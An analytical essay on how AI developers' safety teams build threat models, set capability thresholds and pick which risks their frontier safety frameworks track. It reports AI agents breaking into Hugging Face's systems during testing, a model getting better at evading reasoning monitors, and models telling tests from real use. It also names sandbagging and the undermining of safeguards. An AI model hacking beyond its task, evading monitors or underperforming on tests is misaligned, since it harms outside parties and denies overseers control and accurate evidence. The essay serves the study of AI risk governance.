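# How safety teams at AI developers frame and prioritise catastrophic and misuse risks

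## Safety teams at AI developers and the decisions they make

A safety team at an AI developer assesses the dangers of the developer's models and proposes safeguards or limits on their use. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer scientific questions and can act as agents, working through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before releasing such a model to the public, the developer must decide whether anyone could use it to do serious harm, whether it might do serious harm on its own, and what to do in either case. Safety teams supply much of the evidence for these decisions. They cannot examine every way a model might cause harm, so they work from simplified accounts of the danger, which largely determine what they test.

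The teams are fairly new. When OpenAI described its plans for the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, it had a Safety Systems team and was setting up a second team, Preparedness, to deal with catastrophic risk. Companies have since reorganised and renamed such teams, so it makes sense to use "safety team" for everyone who does this work, whatever their department is called.

### Catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control

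Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or enormous economic damage, for example through a pandemic that somebody started with an AI system's help. Each developer and each law sets its own threshold for "very large", and the term's meaning may vary even within a company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with new legal duties in mind, and the framework allows for a different definition from the one in the company's main safety document.

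Misuse risk is the chance that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, someone with basic knowledge of biology might ask a chatbot for help with the laboratory steps for making a known pathogen. Loss-of-control risk is the chance that an AI system causes harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports on OpenAI's response.

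"Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm, while "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it comes about, so a harm can result from misuse without being catastrophic, or be catastrophic without resulting from misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented. These are all misuse, but hardly any single case would be catastrophic.

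Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a thief tells an agent to steal customer records from a bank, and the agent finds the bank well defended and breaks into a dozen other firms that the thief never mentioned. The theft is misuse, and the other break-ins are loss of control because neither the thief nor the developer intended them. The same hacking skill made both possible.

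### One model from threat model to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the steps leading to its release are fairly representative of safety teams' work. These steps overlap in practice but have a logical order.

Safety teams start with a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what AI adds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, staff keep a threat model for each of three categories of harm, called risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models. In biology, the most immediate concern is a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon but cannot do so alone.

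Staff use the threat model to derive capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes two of OpenAI's thresholds. A model is "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with the right equipment attached, it can do the full engineering or synthesis work without a human. Uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with the tools they already had. OpenAI fixes those tools at 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the help people now get from older chatbots does not make a new model look safer.

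Next are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would help cause severe harm. For example, METR describes how Anthropic staff tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran trials to see how much it helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in an ordinary chat may still have the knowledge to fulfil it.

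OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organises its main tests around capability thresholds that staff set beforehand. Biology has one set of tests for the High threshold and another for Critical, cybersecurity has a set for Critical, and self-improvement has a set for High. These tests are meant to show whether the model reaches each threshold. OpenAI also lists some additional assessments for information only.

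*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's ratings of the two models. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and self-improvement. Astra was the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI had released to outside users. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside it, was rated below High for self-improvement. thezvi doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident.

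Deciding whether a test result crosses a threshold often takes judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card records that, as a precaution, the company treated a 2025 model as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. Similarly, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, after several days of internal tests and input from experts. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers took this approach to biological weapons in 2025, adding safeguards because their tests could not exclude the danger. This rule is cautious and probably good, but it only covers dangers that staff are looking for.

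OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development for models rated Critical, even if it never plans to release them. The safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra covered both misuse by people and loss of control of the model. To limit misuse, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, because tests had found it weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its restrictions. To prevent loss of control, the company relies heavily on monitoring. According to the company's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, monitors track all activity by its most capable research models, and a system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead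 of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

OpenAI reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to thezvi, such monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but will soon be of little use where it matters most.

Release is the last of several decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the system card, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders. EconoTimes reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move from one stage to the next. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees both. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the version in between, because it needed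 more time to meet safety standards. Once a model is approved for release, it becomes a product like any other. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is largely about better slides and spreadsheets, scientific work, and a 20% price cut for software developers.

When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report describing its tests and safeguards. System cards can be long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment under the Preparedness Framework begins on page 71, after sections on jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and the model's tendency to disobey restrictions. Two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research, contributed tests. Even so, most of what outsiders know about the process comes from the developer, which chooses what to include and has a commercial interest in the model.

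### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it assesses and what it will do when its models reach given levels of capability. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind was the third, publishing its first version in May 2024, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such documents, and four more joined later.

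By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from the four developers already named and from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. All twelve companies described safeguards for models in use, but fewer covered the other elements. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

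Most of these practices were voluntary at first, and Anthropic (2026) still described its own policy as voluntary in February. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for signatories to define tiers of risk. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with these rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

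Developers often revise their safety frameworks, sometimes thoroughly. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and it now centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the company's "Critical Capability Levels" and adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. The commentator frontierrisk thought this an improvement but found that the company still relied on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Loss of control is new, as METR had found only the other two domains in Meta's previous framework a few months earlier.

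| Developer | Current framework | Version and date | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | December 2023 (trial version) |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | September 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | May 2024 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 2026 | Frontier AI Framework, in place by December 2025 |

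OpenAI's is the oldest of the four. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by mid-November.

### Choosing what to test before knowing what will go wrong

METR quotes Google DeepMind's method for setting thresholds. Staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each path. If nobody foresees a path, it gets no threshold or test, and the system card will contain no result about it. Test results that show no cause for concern are therefore evidence only about the dangers staff foresaw.

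Developers can miss a danger because no one thought to test for it, but they also have a problem with bad tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed even in a domain that staff examine closely. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Better tests would help with that, but only for dangers that developers have thought to test for.

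A safety team cannot test for everything, because experts, computing power and time before a release are all limited, and a trial with human novices uses a good deal of each. Somebody has to choose what to test. Developers give varying criteria for that choice, which rests on a simplified account of the danger. Part of the account is written down in the threat model. Another part is a mental model, the simplified picture of how something works that a person reasons with, often without writing it down. It might include a hunch about what sort of person becomes an attacker, or about how reliably an isolated computer can contain an agent during a test. EconoTimes reports that, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's view was that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

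It is rarely obvious why an account of this kind leaves out the danger that matters. Two theories from research on other kinds of groups and organisations could explain the omission. Threat rigidity is the proposed tendency of people and organisations under threat to take in less information, centralise control and repeat familiar responses. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor decisions made when group members put agreement ahead of critical examination. It is an open question whether either theory describes what happens inside an AI developer, and there are simpler explanations. The company may have had a commercial reason to focus on other things, or the staff may have had no way of knowing about the danger.

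## What a simplified threat model contains and what it leaves out

A safety team's simplified account of a danger can take four forms: a mental model, a threat model, a quantified risk model and a frame. People often conflate them, which makes mistakes hard to trace. Staff may picture the attacker wrongly, list the wrong steps in the attack, attach bad numbers to the right steps, or frame the problem in a way that rules out the best remedy.

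### Four kinds of simplification

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads, which lets them try out an action before taking it. The model only has to work like the world in the respects that matter for the task, so it can leave out nearly everything else. Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on this idea in *Mental Models* (1983). On his account, people imagine a situation that fits what they know and draw a conclusion from it. The conclusion is valid only if it holds in every situation that fits, but people often stop after imagining one or two.

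If a security engineer at an AI developer learns that one of the company's models played a part in a break-in at a hospital, the engineer might picture a criminal gang that wants a ransom. The same facts would also fit a bored teenager, a foreign intelligence service, or an AI agent that nobody told to attack a hospital. If the engineer never thinks of the agent, the reasoning will still seem sound to them.

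The engineer can turn this picture into a threat model by writing it down in enough detail for colleagues to dispute it. A quantified risk model adds numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected harm in a year as follows:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

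The probability of success is usually a product as well, because the attacker must complete several steps. Experts estimate each number for a world without AI, then again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability. The difference between the two resulting risk estimates is the risk that AI adds.

Risk estimates based on the same threat model can still differ widely. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would add to the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies. They also had a language model estimate the same quantities while playing five invented experts. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten, although both groups used the same attacker and the same steps.

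A frame is a way of describing a problem that determines what counts as its cause, evidence and remedy. The developer and the hospital could agree on every step of the hospital break-in and still frame it differently. If the developer describes it as misuse of AI, the cause is the attacker, the evidence is in the chat logs, and the remedy is to ban the account and train the model to refuse such requests. If the hospital describes it as a failure of its own security, the cause is unpatched software and the remedy is to patch it.

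The term "threat model" is itself a kind of frame. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks do not clearly have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

*Risk Communication* (2002), by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, describes an established method for finding errors in mental models. Researchers first chart how experts think a hazard works, showing which factors influence which. They then hold open-ended interviews with laypeople and compare the answers with the chart. One hazard they studied was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Some interviewees knew a fair amount about radon but believed it contaminated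 a house permanently. In fact it decays within days, so a homeowner can solve the problem by keeping new gas out. Someone who thinks the contamination is permanent might see no point in testing their house.

This method would be harder to use on a safety team. Morgan and his colleagues could treat the experts' account of radon as correct, but the experts' account of AI misuse is itself in doubt. Comparing the mental models of two groups of experts would still show where they differ, but not which group is right.

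### How a company comes to share a simplification

Two theories of management describe how one person's view of the world can become a company's. Both concern firms in general and were written long before AI developers had safety teams.

C. K. Prahalad and Richard Bettis introduced the term "dominant logic" in a 1986 paper about companies that own several different businesses. They meant the way senior managers think about the business and decide where to put its resources. Managers develop this logic in the company's core business, where success reinforces it. If the company then buys a very different business, they tend to run it by the same logic and misread its problems. Dominant logic is broader than a mental model because it includes the tools managers use to act on their beliefs, such as budgets and targets. If the theory applied to safety teams, we might expect staff who learned to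 work in one risk domain to assume the same typical attacker when they move to another.

William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) focuses more on the settings in which people make decisions than on their beliefs. Ocasio starts from the premise that nobody in a company can attend to everything, and argues for three principles. First, what decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they attend to. Second, what they attend to depends on their situation, so the same manager may take a risk seriously in a security review and overlook it in a budget meeting. Third, the company's rules, job descriptions and reporting lines determine who ends up in which situation and which issues they face there.

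On this view, salience (how readily a risk comes to attention and is treated as needing action) depends partly on which meetings a company schedules. Everyone on a team could believe in a danger that never comes up for decision because no meeting covers it and nobody's job is to raise it. The committee that approves OpenAI's threat models is the kind of channel Ocasio had in mind. A danger outside the company's three risk domains would need some other route to the people who decide. The theory can't settle whether this has led OpenAI to neglect anything.

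Ocasio's "answers" also matter, because people notice problems more easily when they already have a way to address them. A developer that is good at training models to refuse harmful requests might therefore find it natural to worry about the people who make them.

### The seven parts of a threat model

A full threat model for misuse has seven parts: the actor, the motive, the resources, the steps, the hardest step, AI's contribution and the outcome. A team can leave some of them blank, but it will still make assumptions about them in its tests. If testers give participants two hours, for example, they are in effect assuming an attacker who gives up after two hours.

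In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes a standard way to describe attackers using six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five. Money, for instance, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and organisation from a lone individual or tiny cluster to an institution of a hundred people or more.

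Zhang gives two example profiles. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for months, with very little money but access to a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five with decent AI skills, rented infrastructure and much more money, but little knowledge of its targets and no patience. Although both could loosely be called "moderately capable", Zhang would test the researcher with planning tasks and trained participants, and the group by measuring how quickly AI fills the gaps in its knowledge over several sessions.

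The tiers still leave room for judgement. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier for AI skill, which is meant for people who run their own models, but describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for good taxonomies, but has not yet shown that different evaluators would use it in the same way.

Developers' own descriptions are much less consistent. Zhang compared twelve published frameworks as of April 2026, some of which the companies have since revised. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gave an unusually specific description of a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft referred to low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA didn't describe the attacker for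 either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Zhang's taxonomy deliberately covers only what attackers can do and leaves out their motives. This makes it easier to apply, but motive affects how many people try, whom they target and when they stop. A team that ignores motive may treat everyone with the right skills as a potential attacker, while a team that assumes attackers want money will tend to dismiss attacks that don't make any.

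In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues inferred the motive from the type of attacker and the type of attack. This inference is reasonable for most ransomware, but it can be wrong. The NotPetya attack of 2017 looked like ransomware, yet victims who paid could not recover their files, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

Most terrorists have had little money. Zhang cites a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which had funding below $50,000. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. A team that assumes a typical budget will miss the rare well-funded attacker, who may matter most.

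Budgets also affect tests of the AI itself. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers let them process more text, which costs more. Testers who economise will therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. Results also depend on whether testers give the model five tries at a task or a hundred.

Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK to list the steps of a cyberattack. This public catalogue sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one computer to another. They included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. This keeps the calculation manageable, but gives any unlisted route a probability of zero. They acknowledge in their methodology paper that they would normally add a term for unlisted routes, but set it to zero for simplicity.

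Adding detail to a threat model can make its estimates less reliable. An expert who estimates whether a hostile state could get into a network can draw on everything they know about such states. If they have to estimate three particular ways of getting in instead, their estimates leave out any fourth way. Experts may also imagine different scenarios at each step of an attack, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could happen.

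Suppose an attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The attacker succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises the last probability to 0.2, the overall chance doubles. If it makes one of the easy steps certain instead, the overall chance goes up by only a ninth. A safety team therefore has good reason to concentrate on testing the hardest step, provided it has identified that step correctly. If it tests an easy step by mistake, it could record large gains that barely affect the attacker's overall chance, or miss a small gain on the hardest step that raises it a lot.

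Leaving easy steps out of a threat model can hide a large combined effect. To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask them to estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Omitting one such step matters little, since AI's help with it could improve the overall chance of success by at most 18%. But an attack consisting of four steps, each with an 85% chance of success, would succeed about half the time, and making all four certain would nearly double that.

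**AI's contribution.** One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. This is a demanding test, because a model might not meet it even if it made an attack ten times cheaper for a criminal group that could already carry it out. Under a definition based on uplift, the same model would be a serious concern.

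Murray and colleagues studied nine cyber scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and found no consistent pattern of AI helping weaker or stronger attackers more, although the AI of late 2025 increased the risk most for amateur phishing. The evidence is weak because human experts estimated only one scenario and simulated experts estimated the rest, and the researchers describe the results as illustrative. Still, the findings are a reason not to take for granted that AI helps beginners most.

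The study measured the outcome of all nine scenarios in dollars so that the results would be comparable, although it notes that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. A team that counts only money will rank an attack on a bank above one on a hospital, while one that counts only deaths will reverse that ranking and may overlook fraud.

### Dangers without an attacker

Some dangers don't fit this format. Chin traces six catastrophic risks from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a capable AI model, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. But for environmental damage, the hazard is data centres that use a lot of energy, and the harm builds up over time without a single event. In gradual loss of control, AI displaces human workers until people lose their autonomy. A team would struggle to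 name an attacker or a hardest step in that process.

Chin also rates the six risks on seven dimensions, such as whether the chain of causes is linear and whether the harm is a direct effect. Developers usually base their capability tests on three of the risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden takeover by an AI. These three get the same rating on five dimensions. In each, a single agent competently does something harmful, through a linear chain of causes, with direct effects that fall mainly on those involved. The ratings for the other three risks (gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict) are more varied.

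I wouldn't rely much on this pattern alone, because Chin chose the last three risks partly for being different. The ratings are one person's judgement, and some are odd, since an epidemic would almost certainly spread beyond the people involved. Chin also maps only one scenario for each risk and doesn't estimate probabilities. But the examples show that a team can carefully fill in all seven parts of a threat model and still have no place to record some kinds of harm.

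### Why teams simplify anyway

The alternative to simplifying is to test everything, but there are soon too many combinations to test. Zhang's 29 tiers combine into 12,500 possible attackers. For cyberattacks alone, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. They narrowed these by favouring attacks that had been common, removing unrealistic combinations and looking for places where AI would make a difference.

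The final nine scenarios were still too many for human experts to cover. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to give about 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges of uncertainty, and then revise them after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They therefore used simulated experts for the other scenarios.

Simplification also helps people work together. If the people on a safety team who design the tests, build the safeguards and advise on release all have the same attacker in mind, they can at least discuss the same threat. Zhang similarly points out that two developers may believe they are measuring the same risk when they have assumed different attackers, so their results aren't comparable. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results.

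Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was biased towards attacks with a long history, even though experts had suggested newer possibilities, such as AI agents acting as attackers in their own right. They thought the bias might be justified over the next twelve months, because new scenarios were probably a small part of the total risk. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how quickly a new scenario can become real, though one case doesn't show that Murray and colleagues were wrong about the total risk.

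### When an omission becomes an error

In an invented example, novices make 200 attempts at some harmful act, and AI raises their chance of success per attempt from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Skilled actors make 5 attempts, and AI raises their chance from 0.02 to 0.025. Multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success per attempt gives the expected number of successes, which is the average if the same period could be repeated many times.

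| Attackers | Attempts | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Skilled actors | 5 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Both | 205 | 0.12 | 0.165 | 0.045 |

AI doubles novices' chance of success and improves skilled actors' chance by only a quarter. But skilled actors start from a much higher base, so they account for 0.025 of the 0.045 expected successes that AI adds. A team that considered only novices would therefore miss about 56% of the added risk.

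A small change in the assumptions can reverse this result. If AI also encouraged novices to make 225 attempts instead of 200, the two groups would add the same amount of harm, and beyond that novices would add more. But if each success by a skilled actor did ten times as much damage, skilled actors would account for 93% of the added harm.

Nobody could measure these probabilities directly. A conventional trial would need about 14,000 skilled people in each group, all attempting the harmful act, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5%. Teams instead test individual steps and infer the rest, so they rely on their threat model both to choose the tests and to interpret the results.

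Leaving part of the threat out of a model, such as skilled actors, is an error when including it would change the ranking of risks, and otherwise it is a harmless shortcut. Suppose the team is comparing this danger with another that does the same harm per success. If AI adds 0.1 expected successes to the other danger, that danger comes first whether or not the team counts skilled actors. If AI adds only 0.03, the other danger comes first when the team counts only novices (0.03 against 0.02), but this one comes first when the team counts everyone (0.045 against 0.03).

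The choice of which actors to include also affects how a team judges safeguards. Refusing to answer basic questions might prevent most of the novices' 0.02 and do almost nothing about skilled actors. Restricting expert-level help might do the reverse, but a team that left skilled actors out of its model would see no benefit in it.

A team can often check an omission without modelling it in full. In the second comparison, the gap between the two dangers was 0.01 when the team counted only novices. Skilled actors making five attempts would close that gap if AI raised their chance of success per attempt from 2% to 2.2%. Experts can probably judge whether a rise of 0.2 percentage points is plausible, even if they can't say whether the true figure is 2.4% or 2.6%.

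## The criteria developers use to select which risks to track

Before a safety team builds a threat model for a risk domain, the company has to decide that the domain is worth tracking. Meta and OpenAI have each published a list of criteria for this decision, and the two lists are nearly identical.

### The published rules

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would plan for an outcome only if the outcome was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI included a similar list in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, crediting Meta's framework in a footnote. OpenAI replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and added "measurable". OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets all five criteria. Tracking means testing for the capability in every major release and preparing safeguards in advance.

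| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Staff can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | Staff can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that actor or at that cost |
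| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

Meta started from harmful outcomes. METR quotes one of them, the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta listed scenarios that could lead to this outcome, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. OpenAI instead starts with a capability a model might have and asks whether it could lead to severe harm.

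Google DeepMind and Anthropic have relied less on checklists. Google DeepMind starts from the paths to severe harm that its staff can foresee. For most of 2025, Anthropic's policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for automated AI research, and listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation. Neither company states a criterion that outsiders could use to dispute its choice of domains.

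OpenAI also has a second tier, which it calls Research Categories, for capabilities that fail at least one criterion but could still contribute to severe harm. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently on a test than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives and gathers resources on its own
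- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Being in this tier can have practical consequences. For instance, if a model is rated High or Critical in any tracked domain, OpenAI's policy on long-range autonomy requires a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

### Where the twelve frameworks overlap

METR's December 2025 comparison lists the threat models in each of the twelve published frameworks. Sorting them into broad domains gives the following counts, though the companies' categories don't match exactly.

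| Domain | Frameworks that name it | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, alone or with others | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack, including malware | 11 | All except Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Loss of control, misalignment or advanced autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI, Microsoft |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
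| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

None of the twelve names concentration of political power or self-harm by users as a domain.

Nearly all the companies track biological and cyberattack risks, which is some evidence that these dangers are serious, but weaker evidence than eleven independent judgements would be. OpenAI borrowed criteria from Meta and a reporting format from Anthropic, and many of the companies wrote their frameworks after making the same promise at the Seoul summit. The lower counts for other risks depend partly on how companies label them. Microsoft includes AI research under advanced autonomy, and OpenAI plans for some loss-of-control risks through its Research Categories, which METR's table leaves out.

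### What the criteria admit and exclude

OpenAI's severity criterion measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. It resembles the threshold in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Harm to political freedom, or to people's trust in each other, counts only if it eventually kills people or costs money. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safety work covers lesser harms.

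The plausibility criterion rules out dangers that nobody has yet described, because staff must be able to identify a causal path. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 assigned a dedicated workstream to look for "unknown unknowns" and add new categories as they emerged. Version 2 describes a broader risk assessment that draws on the company's research and on feedback from outside experts and governments. A new danger found through either process would then have to meet the other criteria to become a tracked domain.

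**Measurability** is probably the criterion that most affects what safety teams work on. For example, OpenAI used to track nuclear weapons together with chemical and biological weapons, but moved them to its Research Categories in 2025. One reason it gave was that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, so the domain's status came to depend partly on what classified information its staff could see. OpenAI also cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

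Developers measure some dangers only indirectly, even in domains they track. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category. It prioritises biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it treats the results as indicators for the whole category. This saves effort, but a model unusually strong in chemistry and mediocre in biology could look safer than it is.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). It left some high-impact biological capabilities unassessed for methodological reasons. The choice of capabilities therefore partly reflected which tests were feasible, and those tested were not necessarily the ones that mattered most.

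A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many benchmarks meant to measure how harmless AI systems are mostly reflected the systems' general capability. OpenAI guards against this by requiring that the tested capability "closely track" the potential for harm, but nobody can check how closely it does so for a harm that has never occurred.

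A **net new** risk is the part of a risk that would not exist without the AI system. OpenAI defines the criterion broadly enough to include some familiar crimes. Ransomware gangs were thriving long before 2021, for example, but cyberattacks can still qualify because an AI model might let one person do what used to take a team, or make an attack cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. On this reading, the criterion excludes only harms that AI does not make much larger, cheaper or easier to cause.

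The 2021 baseline works here as it does in the biology thresholds, but the baseline for safeguards is less fixed. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several developers do, could weaken standards across the industry. If each company stays only slightly safer than the least careful one, safety can decline at all of them.

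**Instantaneous or irremediable.** A risk has to meet only one of these two conditions. A pandemic takes months to spread, but an engineered one might be impossible to contain by the time anyone noticed it, so it qualifies as irremediable. A large cyberattack on hospitals could qualify as instantaneous because patients would suffer at once. When OpenAI announced the criteria, it said they identified capabilities that it was a priority to prepare for in advance. That is a sensible reason to treat slow harms differently, since a company can watch for them after release and change the product.

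This reasoning is weak because it depends on somebody noticing a slow harm and acting on it. A harm that can be remedied may still go without a remedy for a generation. Cigarettes would not have met the criterion, because smoking takes decades to kill and people can stop. Casper and his co-authors recount how tobacco companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation until long after it was needed.

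OpenAI has applied its criteria more strictly to some domains than to others. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe and unpredictable consequences. This causal path is much vaguer than the one from a pathogen to mass death. OpenAI describes the High threshold for self-improvement mainly as an early warning that it should make progress on safety and security before reaching the Critical threshold. That is a reasonable basis for tracking a domain, but it could also justify tracking other risks whose path to mass casualties is unclear.

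### Four hard cases

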